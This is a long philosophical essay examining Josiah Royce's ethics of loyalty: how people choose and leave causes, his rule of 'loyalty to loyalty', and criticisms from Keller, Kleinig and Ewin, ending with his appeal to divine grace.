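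This is much like falling in love and then deciding whether to marry. But much of what Royce calls choosing also happens over many years, as a person puts existing attachments in order. He expects to choose friends he likes, and to serve his family, community and country partly because he finds it interesting, but he refuses to leave the result to chance. His causes have to form a system. When they collide, he will try to reduce the conflict, and he will add new loyalties without giving up old ones. Clara's brother could order his attachments this way without ever having looked for another job.

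The comparison with the magician also suggests a danger, since the magician may not be able to send the spirits away once they have control. Royce says that the loyal have heard their causes tell them "you cannot do otherwise", and he means this as praise. But if the fascination is strong enough, a person's consent is a formality, because she would have gone along anyway. Royce offers no way to tell from the moment of acceptance alone whether she could have refused. One has to see whether she can still judge the cause after joining it, and whether she could ever leave.

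### The Speaker and the samurai

Royce's clearest example of a loyal man choosing his cause is William Lenthall, the Speaker who defied Charles I in 1642, though Royce never names him. Royce tells his listeners to have a cause "chosen by you just as the Speaker had chosen to accept his office". Lenthall accepted the one post the House offered him when he could have declined. He didn't select a cause from several, but he did more than approve of one he had always had.

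Lenthall had already chosen to accept the office when the king arrived, and now he had to choose whether to point out the wanted members or refuse. He answered as if he had no choice, but no precedent had supplied the answer, so he had to use his own judgement to find the words that disclaimed it. Accepting the office had settled whom he would speak for, but he still had to work out what to say. This is good evidence that a person can consent to a cause without using up all their freedom at once.

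The samurai is a harder case than Lenthall, who was a grown man when he took on a recognised office. Critics had said that loyalty destroys self-assertion, independent judgement and peace of mind, and Royce presents the samurai as a loyal man who had all three. He uses this example as Thomas Aquinas used a single contrary consideration, to confront all his opponents' arguments before beginning his own reply. Royce's audience had recently admired the Japanese for their conduct in the war with Russia, and many people had turned to accounts of Bushido, the warriors' code, such as Inazō Nitobe's short book. According to Royce, the samurai was proud to serve his chiefs but never accepted what he took to be tyranny. He applied a complicated code of honour by his own trained judgement, was touchy about his rights, and schooled himself in inner calm.

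None of this shows whether the samurai chose his chief. Royce says only that he was "reared" under the code, and does not explain how he came to serve a particular chief. If he inherited the tie because his father had served the same house, and his training began before he was old enough to judge it, he fails on the strong reading. Royce ends the lecture by urging his listeners to choose a cause and then to serve it "as the Samurai his feudal chief". The comparison is with how the samurai served, and it leaves open whether he chose whom to serve.

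It is also uncertain whether the samurai could have withheld his assent. A man who resists tyranny and interprets his own code might well have refused some lords. But Royce also reports that when Japan modernised, the old feudal loyalties turned "almost at a stroke" into devotion to the nation, and he admires the samurai for being so adaptable. Someone who suspects that loyalty is a tool of rulers could draw the opposite lesson. When a whole class of men moves its devotion from lord to state just as the state is reorganising itself, it looks more as if the reformers redirected them all than as if each man reconsidered. Royce concedes that the Japanese ideal involved some disregard for the individual, and he relies on its admirers' accounts. His samurai is good evidence that loyal people can be proud and clever, but much weaker evidence that they have a say in what they are loyal to.

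### Whether loyalty is servile

Besides the immigrant's son who called loyalty the tool of tyrants, Royce had another critic, a friend who had charge of many students. The friend wanted Royce to tell them that loyalty to their clubs and secret societies did not excuse making mischief and then shielding the culprits. The friend thought each student needed a conscience of his own. Royce saw a general objection in this. He had endorsed Kant's principle of autonomy, yet the loyal person seems to look to her cause, rather than to herself, to find out what to do.

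Other critics thought loyalty was a waste of a life. Some said that people should break burdensome ties and express themselves rather than sacrifice the chance to be themselves. Another of Royce's friends held that inner peace is the chief good and that good deeds flow naturally from a person who has it. Royce replied that stones are peaceful too, and that someone with an active will wants the calm of a person at work.

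Royce answered the teacher much as he had answered the young man. The teacher had chosen his own career, loved its hard tasks and worked at them like a slave, so he was plainly both loyal and independent. This shows that devotion and independent judgement can go together in one man, but the teacher was worried about the students, and his own virtues are no evidence about theirs. Royce set aside the question of whether the clubs deserved loyalty, because at this point he was considering only what loyalty does for the loyal person. But the teacher had also complained that loyalty was harming the students by weakening their consciences, and Royce's reason for setting aside the first question does not apply to that complaint.

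His general argument about independence is better. Royce asks what independence is for, since there is nothing fine in merely being unlike everybody else. He says a self has no plans or purposes except those that its social relations define in one way or another, so the only definite life open to anyone is a social one. If a person lives as society's enemy, society will crush her, and she will never know what she was asserting when she asserted herself. She could conform instead, but individualists despise conformity, and Royce thinks they are right to. The remaining option is to choose a cause and serve it. He concludes that "the only way to be practically autonomous is to be freely loyal".

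Even if people get all their purposes from other people, it doesn't follow that those purposes serve other people. A man may learn the names of the stars from his grandmother and spend his evenings looking at them alone, for no one else's sake. He is neither at war with society nor a conformist, and he acts on a purpose he has made his own. So the argument shows that nobody becomes autonomous without other people, but not that every autonomous person has a cause in Royce's sense.

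The word "freely" creates another difficulty. Using it means conceding that loyalty doesn't help autonomy when people are pressured into it, and the teacher could agree, since a student may join a club for fear of being left out. Royce offers "endless room" for a person's own judgement in choosing a cause, but the teacher was worried about what happens afterwards, since a student who joined the club freely can still lie for it.

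Philosophers still disagree about whether loyalty, once formed, leaves room for judgement. Ashley Purdy (2025), whose argument Kleinig reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that loyalty is insensitive to judgement. On this view, a loyal person acts as soon as she sees that something would help a friend, without weighing whether it is the best thing to do overall, and she may refuse to reconsider even when she can see that good judgement is against the act. Kleinig replies that the loyal person acts quickly because she trusts her friend, and that this trust normally rests on an earlier judgement that the friend deserves it. If the friend asks for help moving a body instead of a sofa, she will start to question that judgement. Kleinig also points to the idea of a loyal opposition, whose members criticise an institution to correct it but stop short of trying to overthrow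 it.

Kleinig is right about most friendships, because people do refuse to help a friend with a dead body. Royce could give the same reply, with Lenthall as his example. But Royce's favourite formula doesn't help him. He repeats throughout the book, with small changes, that the loyal have neither eyes to see nor tongue to speak except as the cause commands, and a student who refuses to tell the dean who broke the window could say the same. Both the student and Lenthall are protecting fellow members from an authority that is looking for them. If Lenthall is admirable and the student is not, the difference must lie in the House and the club, not in the two men's attitudes to their causes.

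### Deciding without knowing

Royce says most about how to choose a cause at the end of the fourth lecture, where he considers people whose loyalties conflict. One example is Robert E. Lee, who was among the men who had served the Union but also felt a special duty to their own states when the American Civil War broke out. The other came from Royce's students, who had used cases like it to test his theory. A young woman has trained for a profession, is devoted to it and looks likely to do a great deal of good. Then illness or death strikes her family, and small brothers and sisters, or nieces and nephews, need someone to bring them up. If she does, she will have to give up her profession entirely.

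Royce tells her to look at the whole situation and predict, if she can, which course would do more for loyalty among people generally. If she can tell, that settles the matter. Knowing that she lacks the ability for some work also settles it, because wasting herself on that work would be disloyal. Usually, though, she can't tell, and Royce says this is ignorance of the world and of her own powers rather than moral doubt. She should keep inquiring only as long as she might still learn something. After that she must decide, "knowingly if you can, ignorantly if you must".

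Royce reasons that the young woman is already committed to serving loyalty, and that for now she can serve it only by choosing. If she keeps putting the choice off, she will have decided to do nothing, which is the one course her commitment rules out. Royce compares this with *The Will to Believe*, in which his friend William James argued that people must sometimes decide what to believe before the evidence can settle the question. Nobody else can tell her which life to take, and Royce thinks it would be an insult to tell her to do as she pleases. Either life is a whole life, and if she decides in this spirit and keeps to her decision, she is morally right.

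This is humane, since she will never find out how the other life would have gone and has no reason to reproach herself for not foreseeing it. It is less convincing about Lee. Royce says that Lee and the loyal men of the Northern armies all acted as his principle requires, and that all of them served the nation that is now united. But nobody could have known in 1861 that things would turn out that way, and Royce has just explained that people must choose without knowing the outcome. Lee did not have to predict anything, however, to know that the Confederacy was fighting to keep millions of people in slavery, and Royce doesn't mention this when he discusses Lee's choice.

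Both examples count against the strong reading of choice. Lee had made the army his career but was a Virginian by birth, and the young woman had chosen her profession but not her brothers and sisters. If selection alone made a cause one's own, neither would have had a conflict of loyalties, because the chosen cause would have prevailed at once. Royce treats the inherited tie as a full rival to the chosen one, and asks only that the person now take a side deliberately instead of drifting.

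### Staying and leaving

Royce thinks that people who have chosen a cause must stay faithful to it. He calls the choice "a sort of ethical marriage", which people enter without knowing how it will turn out. Anyone who turns back breaks up the unity of her own purposes and gives her neighbours an example of disloyalty. She may not leave just because she has grown tired of the cause or wants her freedom. Disloyalty, he says, is "moral suicide", and a person whose loyalty has died may still show signs of life, like torn canvas flapping on a stranded ship.

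When she may leave is less clear, because Royce gives several answers. At his strictest, he says only new knowledge can release her, and it must make it "unquestionably evident" that continuing would betray the cause of loyalty among people. His example is someone who has sworn fidelity to a leader and then discovers that the leader is a traitor to mankind. Elsewhere he says that people should abandon a cause only for a higher or deeper loyalty that actually requires the change, or that they may break ties only for the sake of stronger ones. He also expects people to stay until they have done the work they can do, and to recover from attempting a service for which they prove unfit. A man who discovers that he faints at the sight of blood may presumably leave the ambulance corps, however worthy it is.

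The strictest rule, that a person may give up a cause only on learning that it is unworthy, cannot be the whole of Royce's view. He says the young woman may give up her profession and go home, although the profession is useful and she has done nothing in it to be ashamed of. Perhaps her cause was always a system that included both the profession and the family, and in going home she rearranges it without deserting anything. This fits his view that a person's causes must form a whole. But almost anyone who leaves a cause could call it a rearrangement, so the other loyalty must also require the change. Hers does, because the children need her and she cannot both raise them and carry on as before.

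The example of an old friend of Royce's suggests what a deeper loyalty might be. As a young man he had a scholarly career that he loved, and he could have kept it by helping his powerful chief deceive the public about a matter of fact. He refused, told the truth and went into obscurity, unrewarded and somewhat misunderstood. He gave up his post but stayed true to what had made it worth having, since a scholar who helps deceive the public has stopped doing a scholar's work. Not every justified departure is like this, since the young woman's family is not what gave her profession its point. But when a cause has gone bad, a useful test is whether the person leaving can say what she is still faithful to in it.

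Leaving a cause does not end what a person owes. Royce says that a member of a robber band who comes to recognize humanity's claims must break his oath, but still owes his old comrades something he would not have owed them if he had never joined. He is bound to help them towards a better cause than the one they shared.

This sets him apart from two recent philosophers who disagree about whistleblowers, employees who reveal an organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders. Simon Keller argues in *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007) that disloyalty is sometimes right. Kleinig, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, prefers to say a company can forfeit its claim to loyalty, in which case the whistleblower is not disloyal. Suppose a bookkeeper finds out her firm is dumping solvent in a river and goes to a newspaper. Keller could call her disloyal but justified, while Kleinig could say she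 no longer owed the firm her loyalty. Royce would agree with Kleinig that she has not been disloyal if a deeper loyalty required her to speak. But he would also ask what she would do for her coworkers, who knew nothing about the dumping and may lose their jobs. His answer is the most attractive of the three because it condemns neither her nor her coworkers.

Royce pays less attention to what the bookkeeper might do before she leaves, and the economist Albert Hirschman is more helpful on this. Hirschman thinks that institutions tend to decline, and that loyalty is useful because it keeps people in them long enough to complain and put things right. Kleinig, who sets out this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it too narrow as a justification of loyalty, since people are also loyal to institutions that are doing well. It is still sound advice for the bookkeeper. On Kleinig's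 own view, she should go outside the firm only as a last resort, over something serious, with good evidence and some prospect of making a difference.

It is also unclear who should judge whether someone was right to leave a cause. Royce is strict with himself but very cautious about judging others. He thinks he can call a man disloyal only when he knows which cause the man had committed himself to and what he did to betray it. It is not enough that Royce finds the cause narrow, or would himself be disloyal if he acted the same way. Even neglecting one's family, which usually looks bad, might be what a martyr's faith required. This caution follows from making loyalty depend on personal consent. It protects people whose reasons others can't see, but also people who have simply had enough and give a nobler reason for leaving.

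### Causes nobody chose

Some philosophers think Royce was wrong to connect loyalty with choice. According to Kleinig's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. T. Allen held in 1989 that loyalties, unlike other commitments such as fidelity, are unchosen. If Allen is right, Clara's brother is loyal to the family, whereas Clara and Lenthall, who voluntarily took on their duties, are showing fidelity. His view has some merit, since many people become attached to a family, a town or a religion long before they ask whether they want to be.

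Kleinig answers that people also become loyal to friends and institutions they chose, once these have come to matter to them for their own sake. Ordinary usage supports this, since no one finds it odd to call someone a loyal wife or a loyal colleague. Allen's distinction is also hard to apply over time. A woman who marries chooses her husband but not his parents, and after she has cared for all of them for thirty years, it would be strange to say that she has been faithful to him but loyal to them. Royce avoids the problem by treating fidelity as the part of loyalty that consists in keeping to a decision.

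Keller accepts that many loyalties are unchosen, and he thinks this makes patriotism dangerous. As Kleinig explains his argument in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people do not choose their country and are loyal to it simply because it is theirs. But they take this loyalty seriously and want to justify it, so they point to the country's merits, such as its freedom or fairness, even though these did not make them loyal. When they meet evidence that the country lacks these merits, they tend to explain it away and avoid facing the fact that their loyalty never depended on the evidence. Keller calls this bad faith, a kind of self-deception. He concludes that patriotism "is certainly not a virtue, and is probably a vice".

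Kleinig replies that Keller has fairly described much patriotism, but that it is patriotism gone wrong, and that one might as well condemn love by describing the follies of romance. People owe much of what makes their lives go well to stable states and rich traditions, which may be a good reason to be attached to their own. Patriots can also take evidence seriously. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kleinig adds that someone who sees her country behaving badly has as much reason to question her patriotism as she would have to question a friendship with someone who behaves badly. He admits that questioning patriotism may be psychologically harder, but thinks this does not support a general verdict on unchosen loyalties.

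The two men agree more than this exchange suggests. In *On Loyalty and Loyalties*, his review of Kleinig's 2014 book, Keller protests that he never called loyalty a vice. He holds that loyalties are too various to amount to a single character trait, and that some are virtuous and some are not. He also thinks that grown children have a duty of loyalty to their parents, whom they did not choose. So the lack of choice alone cannot be what makes a loyalty harmful. A daughter can be loyal to her mother without believing that she is an especially good mother, so she has no flattering story to defend and no need to deceive herself. The patriot's self-deception arises because she was loyal first and then claimed that her country had earned it.

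Keller's argument is more awkward for Royce than for Kleinig. Kleinig requires a loyal person only to value the association for its own sake, whereas Royce requires her to believe that the cause has a worth that does not depend on her, and she may have come to believe this because the cause already fascinated her. If she also grew up with the cause and merely approves of it, as she may on the weak reading, she is very like Keller's patriot. And if she is allowed to leave only when the cause's unworthiness is beyond question, she may never leave, because a person in bad faith can always find some reason to doubt it. Told that her country's soldiers have tortured prisoners, for example, she will say that the report must be false because her country is not the kind that does such things.

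Royce knew that loyalty can distort judgement in this way. He remarks that war songs insult enemy soldiers as hirelings and slaves for the same obedience that the singers admire in their own heroes, and he quotes a line of "The Star-Spangled Banner" as an example. He thought that choice would help, because people who know that they can direct their loyalty will ask what their cause is doing to others. It probably does help a little, but chosen loyalties can distort judgement too. Keller himself thinks that good friends, who have usually picked each other, sometimes believe better of each other than the evidence allows. Clara may be as slow to hear anything against the hospital as her brother is to have the flour tested. A readiness to keep looking at the evidence would protect either of them, but Royce asks for it much more plainly before someone chooses a cause than afterwards.

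## Loyalty to loyalty as the rule for choosing a cause

Royce spends two lectures on what loyalty does for the loyal person before he asks which causes deserve it. When he reaches the question, in his third lecture, he begins with causes that somebody has loved and most people would call unworthy, such as a robber band, a pirate crew and a family engaged in a murderous feud. He can't rule these out by appealing to justice or kindness, because he means to explain justice and kindness in terms of loyalty. He has to find the test in loyalty itself. His argument runs as follows:

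1. Loyalty is the supreme good of any person who has it, even when the cause is a bad one.
2. Everybody with normal interests and self-control can have it, so it is as much a good in other people as in me.
3. When I serve a cause, I help its other servants to stay loyal, and so I help them to their supreme good.
4. Some causes live by destroying the loyalty of outsiders, and so take from them the best thing they have.
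5. A cause is therefore good for mankind so far as it furthers loyalty, and evil so far as it destroys loyalty.
6. People have some choice about which causes they serve and how they serve them.
7. So each person should choose and serve a cause in a way that leaves more loyalty in the world.

Royce calls a cause predatory if it "lives by overthrowing the loyalties of others". He admits that even predatory causes do some good by his standard, since a pirate who stands his watch helps his shipmates keep faith with one another. Piracy is evil because of the loyalties it destroys outside the crew. A new grocer may take an old shop's trade and break up a staff who had worked together for years, but the grocer does not live by doing this and would sell as much if the old shop had never existed, whereas pirates need ships to rob. Still, Royce calls any cause evil in so far as it destroys loyalty,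 so the grocer's cause is evil to that extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Royce draws the natural conclusion that every actual community is predatory to some degree, so a loyal person has to keep examining her own and trying to reform it.

Slavery fits the description as well as piracy does, because slaveholders sold husbands away from wives and children away from parents. Under Royce's test, the Confederacy deserves clearer condemnation than Royce himself gave it when he praised Lee. The same entry criticises his fondness for the phrase "lost cause", which his contemporaries would have associated with a romantic picture of the old South.

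Almost all of the argument depends on the claim that loyalty is the supreme good. Royce had supported it mainly by comparing loyal people with people who seek power, which showed at most that loyal people are harder to disappoint. If loyalty is only one good among several, a feud still does harm by destroying loyalty, but a cause may also be good because it cures people or bad because it kills them. Royce accepts the consequences of his stronger claim and says that the worst evil of a feud is the attack on the enemy's loyalty, not on his comfort, property or life. People who have lost a family member to a feud may reasonably doubt this.

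Royce also needs to show why a person should care whether strangers are loyal. Showing that loyalty is good for them is not enough, because he had held that only a person's own will can give her a reason for her duty. He replies that people want to be at one with their world, and that someone who also serves loyalty in general has every loyal person as a fellow-servant. "In principle I should be opposed to no man's loyalty," he says. A contented clansman might answer that being at one with his clan is enough.

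Royce can draw a better reply from his definition of loyalty. A loyal person believes her cause has worth apart from what it does for her. If she learns that it takes from other people what she most values in it, she will find that belief harder to keep. This won't persuade someone who thinks her own people's loyalty counts for more, but it gives most loyal people a reason they could recognise as their own.

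### Serving loyalty through a cause of one's own

Royce's rule is to "be loyal to loyalty", meaning that people should choose and serve their causes so that "there shall be more loyalty in the world rather than less".

Royce had worried that the more freely people choose their causes, the more often those causes may conflict. But the rule depends on choice, because only people with some say in which causes they serve can take a cause's effects on others into account when deciding whether to serve it. The rule also covers how a person serves, so it is useful to people with few options. For example, a soldier who cannot leave his regiment can still refuse to humiliate prisoners.

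Royce expects his listeners to object that nobody can do much for the loyalty of mankind. He agrees that anyone who tries to help mankind as a whole without first helping those nearby wastes the effort. A person should therefore serve a particular cause that fascinates her. Clara serves universal loyalty by running her hospital ward, even if she never thinks about it, provided the ward does not prey on anybody.

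A loyal person also serves the loyalty of others by example. Royce thinks loyalty is contagious, even between people whose causes are unrelated. He believes that standards of scientific truthfulness in America were higher because of the friend who had given up a scholarly career rather than help deceive the public. He offers no evidence for so large an effect, though the friend had plainly influenced him. A more serious difficulty is that devotion to bad causes is contagious too. Royce says only that another person's loyalty inspires him as long as the cause neither arouses his hatred nor injures his own chance to be loyal, but many observers are not decent enough to respond this way.

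Royce has a more practical argument for spreading loyalty rather than money or happiness. A gift of money may teach the recipient to be idle, and people generally prefer to look for happiness in their own way. But anyone can deal honestly with a neighbour and keep faith with him, and so make it easier for him to do the same.

Some philosophers distrust any theory that has people serve their families for the sake of a general principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kleinig discusses a similar idea from the English philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that partiality serves the general good because children would probably be worse looked after if mothers cared equally for all the world's children. Kleinig objects that keeping this reason in mind may weaken a mother's attachment, and that it misses why she cares, which is that the child is hers. Royce is less open to this objection.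 His loyal person serves her family partly because she finds it interesting, and she needs the general rule of increasing mankind's loyalty only when her causes conflict or her service to one of them injures somebody else.

### Deriving the other virtues

Keller (2009), in *Josiah Royce and the ethics of loyalty*, counts only two major philosophical books about loyalty, Royce's and George Fletcher's, and notes that both try to make loyalty the foundation of good moral thinking. Royce holds that every duty people owe one another is a special case of loyalty to loyalty, and that people were already practising it when they first kept a truce in wartime or treated strangers as under the protection of the gods.

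Royce derives duties to oneself from the need to serve a cause effectively, so a loyal person looks after her health and skills for its sake. Her rights have the same source. *Josiah Royce's 1909 Pittsburgh Loyalty Lectures* (Foust 2021) describes how Royce developed this point for a women's club ten months after the book came out. He compared rights to the money in the biblical parable of the talents, which a servant holds for his master and must put to use. This account explains why a nurse may insist on proper rest, but it explains less well why she may refuse to let her employer read her letters, which have nothing to do with nursing.

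For Royce, justice is faithfulness to human ties simply because they are ties. The just person keeps promises, respects other people's loyalties and fights only when she has to defend her own cause. Benevolence concerns other people's inner lives. Royce thinks nobody has a greater good than loyalty, so the greatest kindness is to help someone be loyal, and their general welfare matters because it makes them better able to serve their cause. Without loyalty, he thinks, justice becomes "a vicious formalism" and benevolence "a dangerous sentimentalism".

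Royce explains business honesty by its effect on public confidence. He says the financier whose last betrayal sets off a panic does far more harm to general trust than to the people he cheats directly. His Boston audience would have understood, since the Panic of 1907 had begun only weeks earlier. Royce may be right about panics, but he also says that honesty is not even mainly a duty to the people one deals with. A man who sells a widow worthless shares has surely wronged her more than anyone else.

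Truthfulness is the clearest example of these derivations, because Royce gives two reasons for it. When I agree to talk to someone, the tie between us becomes my cause for the moment, and I serve it by telling the truth. Telling the truth also strengthens people's confidence in one another, which helps them to be truthful and loyal in turn.

Suppose a traveller asks a porter which platform the Boston train leaves from, and the porter, out of boredom, sends him to the wrong one. The traveller misses his train, assumes he misheard and never finds out. Nobody's confidence in mankind has suffered, so Royce has to explain the wrong by the tie between the two men. But an exchange of two sentences is hardly a cause by his own definition, since the porter does not love it and it would be odd to speak of his thoroughgoing devotion to it. Royce could reply that the porter betrayed a larger tie, perhaps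 the one between railwaymen and travellers, or between human beings in general. That is more plausible, but it comes close to saying that the porter owed the truth to anyone who asked him, which is the duty Royce set out to explain.

A tie can also give someone a reason to lie. Suppose a patient with an hour to live asks Clara whether the son he quarrelled with has written, and the son has not. Her tie to the patient and her devotion to comforting the sick might lead her to say that he has. People's general trust in one another gives her a reason not to, though a weak one if nobody will ever know. A strict truth-teller and a kind liar could each claim to be the loyal one. Royce knew of such cases, since truth-telling was one source of the conflicts he put to his Pittsburgh audience. His derivation shows that loyal people will usually be truthful, but it does not establish his claim that loyalty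 is "the whole duty of man".

The derivation of benevolence has a similar weakness. Ewin mentions parents who look after a child certain to die of illness before adulthood. He uses the case to show that human ties do not rest on bargains, but it is also awkward for Royce. Loyalty to the family may explain the parents' devotion. However, a neighbour who sits up with the child does so because she wants its pain to stop, not to make it better able to serve a cause.

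Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy, a German-born social philosopher, thought it was a mistake to try to explain everything by loyalty. First Things' *The limits of loyalty* reports that he regarded loyalty as a power that ties people to the past and can never justify a decisive break with it. He said it makes no sense to claim that a man leaves his parents for the wife of his choice out of loyalty. Royce can answer part of this, because he allows people to break a tie for the sake of a deeper loyalty and he separates love from loyalty. He can agree that the man marries for love and becomes loyal to the marriage, but then the loyalty came from something good that was not itself loyalty.

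### Two families and a weir

Royce's example of a destructive conflict is the family feud, which is a good case for testing the rule. Suppose the Rudds and the Vales farm opposite banks of a river. Forty years ago a Vale killed a Rudd in a quarrel over a weir, and the families have burned each other's barns ever since. Martin Rudd is twenty-two and fond of his family. His uncles expect him to help smash the Vales' new sluice on Saturday night.

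By Royce's test, Martin has to look at how his cause affects loyalty. The Rudds feed their old people, bring in the harvest together and would nurse him if he fell ill, all of which sustains loyalty. The feud aims to ruin the Vales, who are loyal to their family as Martin is to his. But the Rudds could remain a family without the feud, so the predatory part of his cause can be separated from the rest, which would not be true if the Rudds were pirates.

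If Martin goes on Saturday, he supports his uncles' loyalty to one another and attacks the Vales'. If he leaves for the city, he harms no Vale, but he deserts his family and does nothing to end the feud. Royce would have him stay, work harder than anyone at the harvest, refuse to touch the sluice, and look for a Vale who is as tired of the feud as he is. They might agree to repair the weir together, which would give both families a shared cause. If the Vales come to burn the farm, he may defend it, since Royce allows fighting when defending one's cause makes it unavoidable. He must still respect the Vales' devotion to each other while fighting them.

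His uncles could reply that the feud holds the Rudds together, and they may be right. Families often unite best against an enemy, as countries do. Royce himself says that defeat has deepened the loyalty of the Irish and the Poles. If peace came, the cousins might drift off to the towns, and in ten years there could be less loyalty on both banks than there is now. Royce assumes that conflict destroys more loyalty than it creates, but he has good evidence only that it often destroys a great deal. If the point is simply to have as much loyalty as possible, Martin might have to join the feud.

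### More loyalty, or respect for each person's loyalty

Royce would hardly accept that conclusion, but some of his wording suggests it. He speaks of "the greatest possible increase" of loyalty and of "a maximum of increase", which implies that a person should bring about as much loyalty as she can, wherever it occurs. Elsewhere he says that the rule obviously requires people to "respect loyalty in all men, wherever you find it", and that it shall not be his cause to destroy other men's loyalty. On this reading, everyone must respect each person's loyalty, and nobody may damage it to produce more loyalty somewhere else.

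The two readings usually agree, because attacking people's loyalties is seldom a good way to create more loyalty, but they can give different answers. Suppose eight elderly men in a harbour town have run its lifeboat for thirty years. A faster boat along the coast now answers most of the calls, but the men still turn out for practice every Sunday. A youth worker wants their boathouse for a sailing club, which would give sixty bored teenagers the first thing they have ever cared about. The men won't give it up, and there is no other building. She could get it by lying to the council that the roof is unsafe.

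On the totalling reading, she should probably lie, because sixty teenagers would gain a cause while eight men would lose theirs, too late in life to find another. The lie might damage public trust, but only slightly if she is careful. On the respecting reading, she may plead with the men, invite them to teach the teenagers or raise money for a shed, but she may not break up their crew by a trick, because their loyalty preys on nobody and she has no right to sacrifice it.

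The totalling reading also requires a way of adding up loyalty, which Royce does not provide. Sixty teenagers' enthusiasm might last one summer, whereas the lifeboatmen have given thirty years. There is no obvious way to weigh the number of loyal people against the depth or duration of their devotion.

The passages fit together best if people should aim to increase loyalty within the limits set by respect for other people's loyalty. Royce suggests this when he says that avoiding unnecessary conflict with other people's causes is only the negative side of loyalty to loyalty, and then asks what more one can do. On this interpretation, Martin leaves the sluice alone even if the feud keeps the Rudds together, and the youth worker keeps looking for a building.

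But some loyalties prey on others, and respecting them is harder. Royce says a person may have to fight someone else's cause, but may condemn only the cause and never that person's spirit of loyalty. When the police break up a gang, they take away its members' cause, which is what Royce said made feuds so terrible. He can still distinguish the police from the feuding families, because the gang attacked first, the police are defending other people's ties, and someone should afterwards help the members find a better cause. But these considerations are about who is wronging whom, and a count of the world's loyalty would leave them out.

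### The loyal Nazi

Royce can accept Ewin's argument that a Nazi can be loyal, because he never said that loyalty was always directed at something good. He can still condemn the Nazi's cause, which is a clear case of a predatory one, since the party set out to destroy whole peoples, with their families, congregations and friendships. But it is hard to accept Royce's view that the Nazi, in being loyal, has achieved the chief moral good of his own life.

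Ewin describes a second Nazi, whose case is harder for Royce to explain. This man believes everything the party teaches, but he cannot stand the thought of putting Jews and Gypsies into gas chambers, so he betrays the party. He regards this as weakness and squeamishness. Ewin says that his disloyalty reflects some virtue, even if it is one he would not want to admit to. Most people would agree, but Royce has difficulty saying why. The man has no deeper loyalty that requires him to leave, only revulsion, and Royce normally treats mere feelings as material that a cause has yet to organise. Royce might say that the man is unknowingly loyal to his ties with other human beings, since Royce allows that people can serve a cause they could not describe. It seems simpler to say that the man felt pity, and that pity is good whether or not it belongs to any loyalty.

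Kleinig defends loyalty against Ewin in another way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he classes it as an executive virtue, one that helps people carry out what other virtues require. Sincerity and conscientiousness are also executive virtues, and sincerity is still a virtue even though racists can be sincere. He says that a Nazi who let Jews escape only because they had bribed him would be doubly deficient, both self-serving and poor at forming close bonds. This is a reasonable defence of loyalty, but Royce could not adopt it without giving up his system. Kleinig holds that executive virtues need guidance from substantive ones such as compassion and kindness, which Royce wanted to derive from loyalty. Foust sides with Royce, and says his own earlier book defends the view that loyalty is central to a moral and meaningful life, not one virtue among others.

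Ewin's other reason for denying that loyalty is a virtue is that it requires people to set aside some of their good judgement. He contrasts it with courage, which includes judging which risks are worth taking. Someone who dives from a third-floor window into a bucket of water to amuse his guests is therefore foolhardy rather than courageous. Ewin finds no judgement that separates loyalty from jingoism in the same way. He argues that judging the object to deserve loyalty can't play this role, because that would make an account of loyalty circular.

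Although Ewin does not discuss Royce, Royce's order of explanation avoids this circle. He defines loyalty without mentioning worth, and then defines a worthy cause by its effect on loyalty. So he could concede that plain loyalty is not a virtue and claim that loyalty to loyalty is, since it includes a judgement about what one's cause does to other people, which the jingo fails to make. Ewin concludes that loyalty is the raw material of the virtues and of some vices, which is close to Royce's view of a loyalty that does not yet take account of other people's. Ewin would still doubt whether a person can keep judging her cause and remain as devoted as Royce wants. Ewin's loyal executive turns down a better offer against good commercial judgement. Royce's rule could require much more than leaving a firm, since a person may have to turn against something she has loved for years.

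### Whether the rule is circular or empty

Royce insists that each person needs a special cause with work of its own, and that nobody can be loyal to "barren abstractions". If loyalty itself were a person's only cause, they would be devoted to being devoted and would have nothing to do. Martin's family, for example, has a harvest to bring in. Loyalty to loyalty governs how he serves the family but does not replace it, much as a rule against cheating governs how people play chess but does not give them a game to play.

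A more damaging criticism is that the rule leaves most questions open. It excludes pirates, but it gives little help to someone choosing between nursing and teaching. Royce knew the old complaint that moral philosophers offer fine principles but can never apply them to a hard case. Foust shows how he tried to answer it in Pittsburgh with three principles for what he called the art of loyalty. People should train themselves to bring their causes into harmony. When causes seem to conflict, they should look for a deeper loyalty that the causes share. If that fails, they should keep the earlier loyalty unless a real change in their understanding requires otherwise.

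Foust thinks the first two principles were more or less present in the 1908 book and the third marks an important advance. To illustrate the second, he says that a person torn between two relatives should remember her loyalty to the family as a whole. Suppose her brother and sister both want their late father's house. Loyalty to the family gives her a good reason not to take sides out of spite, and a reason to suggest selling the house and sharing the money, but it doesn't determine who should have the house if they refuse to sell. The principle of the prior loyalty does settle the question, but only by which tie came first, and a tie's age has no obvious connection with how much loyalty will result from keeping it.

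Royce did not think that this counted against him. Foust quotes him telling a later class that his doctrine was not a set of rules to learn by heart. He compared it to a fine art, simple in spirit and endlessly complicated in its details, except that anyone can become good at it. This is a fair reply to people who want a procedure, since no moral theory supplies one that works without judgement. But an art also needs some standard for telling good work from bad, and Royce judges a cause only by its effect on loyalty. Suppose that a town can support either a fever hospital, whose nurses do their work competently and go home, or a brass band whose members are devoted to one another. Neither preys on anybody, and the band may well produce more devotion. Royce could reply, perhaps rightly, that the hospital does more for loyalty in the end because it returns patients to their families and callings.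 But people in the town are dying of typhoid, and that is reason enough to build the hospital without settling the question.

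## Grace and divine purpose in Royce's account of devotion

Royce's rule tells people how to choose between causes, but he didn't think that choosing produces devotion. He thought something outside a person had to stir her before she could accept a cause. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* he explained this by comparing a cause to divine grace, the help that Christians believe God gives to people who could not save themselves. Five years later he made grace central to his ethics, which made it less clear how much of a person's loyalty was up to her.

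### Accepting grace

In the 1908 comparison, the sinner has to accept grace because, as Royce says, "a grace that merely compels can never save". A man whom soldiers march to church every Sunday is not devout, and on this view God could not make him devout by force either.

The word "merely" leaves a harder case open. God might change what the man wants, so that he goes to church gladly. Nobody would be dragging him, but his gladness would be God's work. Augustine came to believe that grace works this way and that even the will to accept it is a gift. Royce does not say here whether acceptance must come from some part of the person that grace has not changed.

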